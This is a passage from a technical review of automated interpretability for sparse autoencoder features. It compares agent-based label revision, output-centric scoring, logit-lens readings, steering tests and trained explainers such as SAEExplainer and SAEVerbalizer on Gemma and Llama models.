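| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Delphi | Detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity | 81.6% against 83.8% |

Agents improve scores most when the test uses text written from the label, which is also how they check their own work, and little or not at all when it uses recorded passages. The gains can still be real. When an agent narrows "negative contractions" to "can't", the new label is much better for writing text that activates the feature. The correction can hardly raise the score on detection with random inactive passages, because the broad label already scores well there and a longer label may make the scorer less accurate.

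The baselines also differ. Neuronpedia's method uses only the top-activating examples, while Delphi can sample from the whole range of activations. The explainer models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. A study that gave several agents the same features and explainer, and scored them on both generated text and hard negatives from a corpus, would be more informative than another comparison on an agent's own score.

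### When the extra cost is worth paying

InterpAgent needs 13 calls to a language model, about 17,000 tokens and three minutes for each feature. Using GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o mini would raise its cost per feature from $0.006 to about $0.12. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, explaining an SAE with 16,000 features would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000, and the evidence so far gives no reason to expect better detection scores.

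The cost is trivial for a few important features. If someone plans to use a feature in a monitor or publish a claim about what it represents, it is worth spending a dollar to find out whether it responds only to a single word, such as "can't". The loop is most useful when the active passages all share a word, come from a narrow corpus, or fit two labels equally well, because new text can then separate explanations that the recorded passages don't distinguish.

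It makes sense to label every feature first with a method that takes little compute, then test the important labels on hard negatives and about 20 texts written for the test. Labels that pass can stay. For the others, two or three rounds of revision are a reasonable limit, because more than half of DAFI's features needed no more than two, and in long runs a good label can be replaced by a worse one. Every version is worth keeping, along with the texts that proved it wrong.

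The final label should be chosen using texts that weren't used to revise it, preferably written by a different model, and some recorded passages. Fifty texts of each kind are enough to tell a rate of 0.7 from one of 0.9, but five are too few. A person should also read the chosen label, since none of these scores penalizes a label that is accurate but unreadable. If the label keeps failing although the feature seems consistent, describing the feature's input in more detail may not help, because the feature may depend on what the model is about to write. Seven of Parkhamchuk and Payne's 50 features made sense only in those terms.

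## Explaining a feature from its effects and its direction

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model say than by what activates them. For example, a hypothetical feature that promotes the word "sorry" might be active after passages about a complaint, a spilled drink or a late train. An explainer that reads only these passages has to work out what they share, although "makes the model say 'sorry'" would be a good label. Features like this are output-centric, and explaining them requires evidence about the model's output.

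### Scoring a label for a feature's effect

Paulo and colleagues found a "reputation" feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. It is active where the next words are likely to be about reputation, but it had a detection score of only 0.6. To describe its input, an explainer would have to approximate everything the model computes before that layer, which gets harder as models become more capable. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple.

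To score a label for an effect, Paulo and colleagues intervene on the feature while the model writes. They then check whether the resulting text makes the label more probable. Let $z$ be the label, $g$ a normal continuation of the prompt $x$, and $i$ a continuation written during the intervention. A scorer model gives the probability of the label after each text, and the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\,\bigr]$$

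If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.02 after the changed text, the score is ln 20, or about 3.

A strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to label, because the model repeats the same few words. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the average KL divergence between the probabilities with and without it.

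Features of a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than features of an untrained one, and real labels scored higher than random ones. The intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so some features with poor input labels have good output labels. But because the correlation is slight, a low fuzzing score is only weak evidence that a feature is output-centric. The comparison also covers only one layer.

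### Reading the tokens that a direction promotes

A feature's weights show part of its effect without any text. At the end of a language model, a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction $v_i$ by the same matrix gives the tokens that the feature promotes directly. The encoder has a direction too, $w_i$, and comparing it with the token embeddings $W_E$ gives the input tokens most likely to activate the feature:

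$$\ell_i^{\text{out}} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v_i) \qquad\qquad \ell_i^{\text{in}} = W_E\,w_i$$

Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read features this way in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. These are four features from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B:

| Feature | Some of the tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled, coldest |
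| 7099 | your, Your, and words for "your" in other languages |
| 9569 | perfection, perfect, flawless |
| 16382 | Ex, ex, EX, exh, eks |

The difference between words and concepts also matters when explaining a feature's outputs. Feature 0 promotes words about cold, while feature 16382 seems to promote a spelling.

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of the two Gemma 2 models pass. This share depends on their thresholds, and the spelling test excludes features that promote different words of one kind, such as names of holiday resorts. The changes with depth are more informative. In Gemma 2, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share based on promoted tokens rises from almost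 zero in the early layers to more than half in the last one, while the share based on input tokens is high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

The models differ partly because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones. In a model like Llama, a list of the tokens an early-layer feature promotes is therefore unlikely to help explain it, and it is better to examine the feature's encoder.

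To check the lists against the model's behaviour, Liu and Deng removed semantic features from passages that strongly activated them. The logit of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features that were non-semantic and of similar size. Some difference is expected because a feature whose direction is close to a token's own direction should affect that token's logit, but later layers could have cancelled the effect.

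Other features mainly affect which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the matrices that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. This identified features that should strongly affect attention, and removing one of them changed the relevant attention far more than removing a control of similar size. Such a feature may not promote any recognizable word, so a list of its output tokens can be as misleading as a list of its activating passages.

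### Steering the model and comparing outputs

Reading the weights misses anything that later layers do with a feature. Steering includes those layers, because the researcher strengthens the feature and then runs the rest of the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evidence and found that labels were more faithful when they combined descriptions of input and output.

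He and colleagues use an output score from that work. The subject model continues three short prompts, such as "I think", while the program strengthens the target feature, and then does the same for each of two random features. A judge model is given the target feature's label and the three sets of continuations, and must pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The program adjusts the strength of each intervention to produce a chosen KL divergence, for the same reason as in the intervention score.

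A vague label can pass this test because the wrong answers come from random features, just as a vague label can pass detection with random passages. The test also uses the same prompts for every feature, including features that would normally be off in them. A feature may have a different effect in passages where it is naturally active.

*From Input to Output* strengthens features in their activating passages instead. Its agent, DAFI, records which tokens' logits rise or fall, and a judge model marks the tokens that fit the output label. The score is the marked tokens' share of the total logit increase, minus a penalty for marked tokens whose logits fall. Suppose a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" accounts for 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. The label "adjectives for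 animals" also fits "fierce", so it loses 1.5/6 and scores 0.58.

On 100 features, DAFI's labels averaged 66.7 percent on this score, compared with 27.8 percent for Token Change, one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods. DAFI revises its labels using the same score and uses about 150 times as many tokens per feature, so the gap reflects DAFI's repeated attempts more than the weakness of Token Change's evidence.

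### Different meanings at the two ends

DAFI describes a feature's input and output separately, then tries to explain how they are connected. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". A label that mentioned only cats or only affection would describe the feature's input or its output, but not both. The paper also gives real cases.

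Of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed DAFI's tests. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of them:

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Building materials; promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism; promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
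| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress"; promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The 70.7 percent figure makes input labels seem worse than they are. Many of the connected pairs are expected in a model that predicts the next word. Text about tourism often goes on to name a destination, and text about eligibility often goes on to mention applying, so someone who knew only the input label could guess roughly what these features promote. The label would be more misleading for a feature in the first layer that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Whether two meanings are the same or only connected is also partly a matter of judgement. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers reviewed them.

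It therefore makes sense to give a feature a two-part label, such as "active on words about tourism; promotes names of destinations". Finding the promoted tokens takes very little compute, and keeping the parts separate prevents an explainer from combining them into a vague phrase such as "travel-related concepts".

The extra information can help with choosing features for steering. On 500 concept-feature pairs from the steering benchmark AxBench, a filter based on DAFI's descriptions did 23.2 percent better than no filter and 30.5 percent better than an existing filter based on output scores. By those figures, the existing filter did slightly worse than no filter, so a high output score alone doesn't show that a feature will be useful for steering.

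### Effects that change with the context

An output label assumes that a feature has roughly the same effect each time it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how all the logits changed. If $u_c$ is the direction of the change in context $c$, scaled to length 1, they measure consistency over $n$ contexts by the average similarity between pairs:

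$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \ne c'} u_c \cdot u_{c'}$$

The value is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. In three types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, few features had effects in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied within a small number of directions. The effects of features for operations, such as copying, were mostly scattered.

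A feature that helps the model copy text can promote unrelated words in different prompts. If a prompt contains a random sequence of words twice, the model should predict, during the second occurrence, whatever word came next in the first. The feature therefore promotes "enlarged" in one prompt and "find" in another. Its label should describe the copying, with something like "repeats what came next last time", which a list of tokens from a single context could not suggest.

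These features can still be important. In one task, each prompt assigned labels to random groups of words, and the model had to label a new list correctly. Removing nine features from a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 percent on average. Hoang and colleagues selected only features that were active in at least 90 percent of the examples, so the result doesn't show how common such features are in the SAE as a whole.

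Activation data alone can't settle what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for a broad class of functions from internal activity to output. Two functions can agree on every activation in the data and respond differently when an intervention moves the activity in a direction that the data doesn't cover. But anyone with access to the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in the internal activity would affect the output. If $H$ is the activity, $F(H)$ the output of interest and $\Delta(H)$ the intervention, the estimated effect is

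$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

Removing a feature with activation $z_i$ at one token subtracts $z_i v_i$ there, so the estimated effect of the removal is $-z_i$ times the product of $v_i$ and the gradient. One backward pass, which computes the gradient, gives this estimate for every feature on a prompt. The estimate had the right sign for 91 to 97 percent of single-feature removals that had any effect. A linear model of how activations and output vary together predicted the sign correctly for 17 to 35 percent.

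Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis to illustrate that a feature's statistical link to a task can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. They studied scores for selecting features, not written labels, but a label based only on activations has the same limitation.

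### Asking a model what a direction means

Other methods give the explainer no text. They insert the feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations, as if it were the meaning of a word, and have the model describe it.

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, did this without any training. They asked the subject model, "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?", and replaced its activity at the placeholder X in an early layer with

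$$h' = s\,v_i$$

The model gave contradictory explanations when the scale $s$ was too small, and generic ones such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words" when it was too large. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 answers per feature at different scales and ranked them by how similar the activity at the end of the prompt was to the feature's direction and by how certain the model was about the first word of its answer.

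A judge model found that the answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for a little over half of the features. Kharlapenko and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. By a strict standard, the self-explanation alone was right for 20 features and Neuronpedia's label alone was right for 21. By a looser standard, the numbers were 33 and 9. Neuronpedia's labels for this SAE came from GPT-3.5 and a few top examples, so they are a weak baseline.

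The two standards differ because self-explanation tends to give a word's meaning without the word itself. One feature is strongly active on "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while the model described what compiling means. Another feature is active on words that begin with "Char", and the model's answers included definitions of charity and charming, neither of which would lead a reader to the spelling. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times recovered the token in some cases, so both prompts are worth using.

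Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model for this kind of task in *Activation Oracles*. The model learns to answer questions in ordinary language about activity that a program inserts into it, and its training signal is the correct answer to each question. It can therefore describe many kinds of internal activity, not only SAE features. He and colleagues used the same insertion method for SAEExplainer, their own model. After the second layer, they add the direction to the existing activity $h$ at a placeholder token:

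$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\,v_i$$

The fraction makes the added vector as long as the activity already there, so nobody has to search for a good scale.

### Training on the feature's own activations

SAEExplainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature in a new set, and another language model writes four texts from each candidate. The reward for a label $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts $t$ produces:

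$$s(e) = \max_t\, a(t)$$

The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred label $y^+$. The rejected label $y^-$ is normally the best candidate whose reward is at least 15 percent lower. A method called direct preference optimization then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

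Here $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer produces a label, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a copy of the explainer saved before this stage, and $\beta$ limits how far the two can diverge. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. He and colleagues run the procedure twice, using the improved explainer to write the second set of candidates.

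The table compares the labels on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The generation score here is the share of texts written from the label that activate the feature at more than half of its recorded maximum. The last two columns give the output score, averaged over six layers of three models, and the results of a test with people.

| Author of the label | Generation score | Output score | Output score, six layers | Correct answers by people, out of 50 |
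|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21.0% | 62.7% | 59.2% | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles | 20.3% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 63.3% | 62.5% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 71.0% | 67.1% | 43.7 |

On this layer, labels by GPT-5 and Claude had almost twice the generation score of the default labels, but their output scores were less than one point higher. A better description of the activating text evidently adds little information about the feature's effect. SAEExplainer's labels did improve the output score, although its reward doesn't depend on output. This is some of the best evidence that the decoder direction contains useful information that the text doesn't. SAEExplainer's labels don't always have this advantage. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, all five kinds of label scored between 33 and 40 percent, close to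 guessing.

In the test with people, three annotators used a label to decide which of two similar texts activated the feature. With 50 features, guessing would give 25 correct answers. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude is three answers, which could easily be chance, but its lead over the default labels is much larger. The improvement is therefore not limited to the kind of text He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer on.

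### Training on filtered labels

SAEVerbalizer, by Meng and colleagues, learns only by imitation. It inserts the direction at the same layer that the SAE was trained on, at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activity at those four tokens, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. Training leaves the layers up to that point unchanged and adjusts the later ones to make the feature's Neuronpedia label as probable as possible. Meng and colleagues also trained a separate version of the model for each of several other values of $\alpha$. Agreement with the reference labels was similar from 0.1 to 1 and fell sharply only at 0.01.

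Many default labels are wrong, so Meng and colleagues first had a language model remove features whose top examples lacked a clear pattern or didn't fit the label. They then measured how often SAEVerbalizer's labels agreed with the remaining Neuronpedia labels for features outside the training set. These are some results after training on 12,000 labels:

| Gemma 3 model | Layer | Random features | Random features, stricter filter | Low-numbered features, stricter filter |
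|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| 1B | 22 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 4B | 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| 4B | 29 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 27B | 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 27B | 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

The highest figure applies only to low-numbered features, which these SAEs are trained to prioritize and which more often had good labels. For a random feature that passed the filter, agreement was about one in two even in the best case, and it rose only to 52 or 56 percent with four times as many training labels. The standard for agreement was also loose, since a label could be broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it.

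Agreement was lower in later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. The SAEs also differ from layer to layer, so the features in later layers may be harder to label.

Self-explanation and SAEExplainer both need a model whose internal activity has the same dimensions as the direction. Meng and colleagues avoid this by training a matrix $W$ that converts activity in one model into the corresponding activity in another. The 27B model then labels the direction $Wv_i$. Compared with training the smaller model to label its own features, this worked slightly better for the 1B model and slightly worse for the 4B model.

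### Do these labels avoid the faults of labels from text?

Meng and colleagues argue that labels based on activating text are superficial because they describe what the examples have in common instead of what the feature represents. Their explainer isn't given the examples, but it was trained on thousands of labels derived from such examples. SAEExplainer also started from labels of this kind. If Neuronpedia's labels regularly describe the input of a feature that is really about the output, a model trained to imitate them will learn to do the same.

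He and colleagues' results suggest that imitation alone adds little. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, they tested whether texts written to fit a feature's label activated the feature more strongly, on average, than unrelated sentences did. The default labels passed for 49 percent of features. SAEExplainer's labels passed for at most 48 percent after it learned to imitate the default ones, judging by the gains reported for later stages, and for 68 percent once training was finished. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing labels on the subject model, and an explainer that reads text could use such tests too.

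Measuring agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that SAEVerbalizer is better than Neuronpedia, because a correct new label counts as a failure when Neuronpedia's label is wrong. The "forever" feature shows that the direction can add something, since SAEVerbalizer named the word where Neuronpedia described its meaning. Self-explanation makes the opposite mistake with "compile". SAEVerbalizer may have learned to name words because it was trained on labels that often do.

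SAEExplainer's reward has a different weakness, since it depends only on the highest activation among the four texts. If the texts from one label activate a feature at 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the texts from another at 9, 0, 0 and 0, the second label gets the higher reward, although only one of its texts activates the feature. This could encourage labels that list many specific triggers, because only one of them has to produce a very high activation.

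Some of the labels list several specific items. One mentions the Dart programming language, two of its libraries, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A text containing all of them activated the feature at 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6, while a text based on the default label about web development left it at zero. The new label is clearly better for activating the feature, but this result doesn't show which of the listed items matter, which could be tested by removing them from the text one at a time.

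He and colleagues also found a drawback to selecting for high activations. When they increased the number of candidate labels per feature from two to six and then to ten, the generation score rose each time and the output score fell. They suggest that the winning labels became too narrow to convey the feature's general meaning. A reward that combined the average of the four texts, near misses and the output score would favor a list of triggers less.

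The decoder direction is also only half of a feature, because the encoder direction determines when the feature is active. Liu and Deng found that the two directions are closely aligned in Gemma 2's SAEs, so the decoder direction there also contains a good deal of information about the input. In an SAE where the directions differ more, a label based on the decoder alone could misdescribe the text that activates the feature, even if it describes the effect correctly.

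These explainers are still useful for producing candidate labels quickly. Training SAEVerbalizer's largest version takes about two hours on four A100 processors, and it then labels each feature with a short answer, without searching a corpus. Preparing the training labels takes the most resources. SAEExplainer takes longer to train because it must test its candidates, but it can also label new features without a corpus. Either model will produce a fluent phrase for any vector, even a vector that means nothing. Inserting random vectors of the same length and scoring their labels in the same way would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the explainer.
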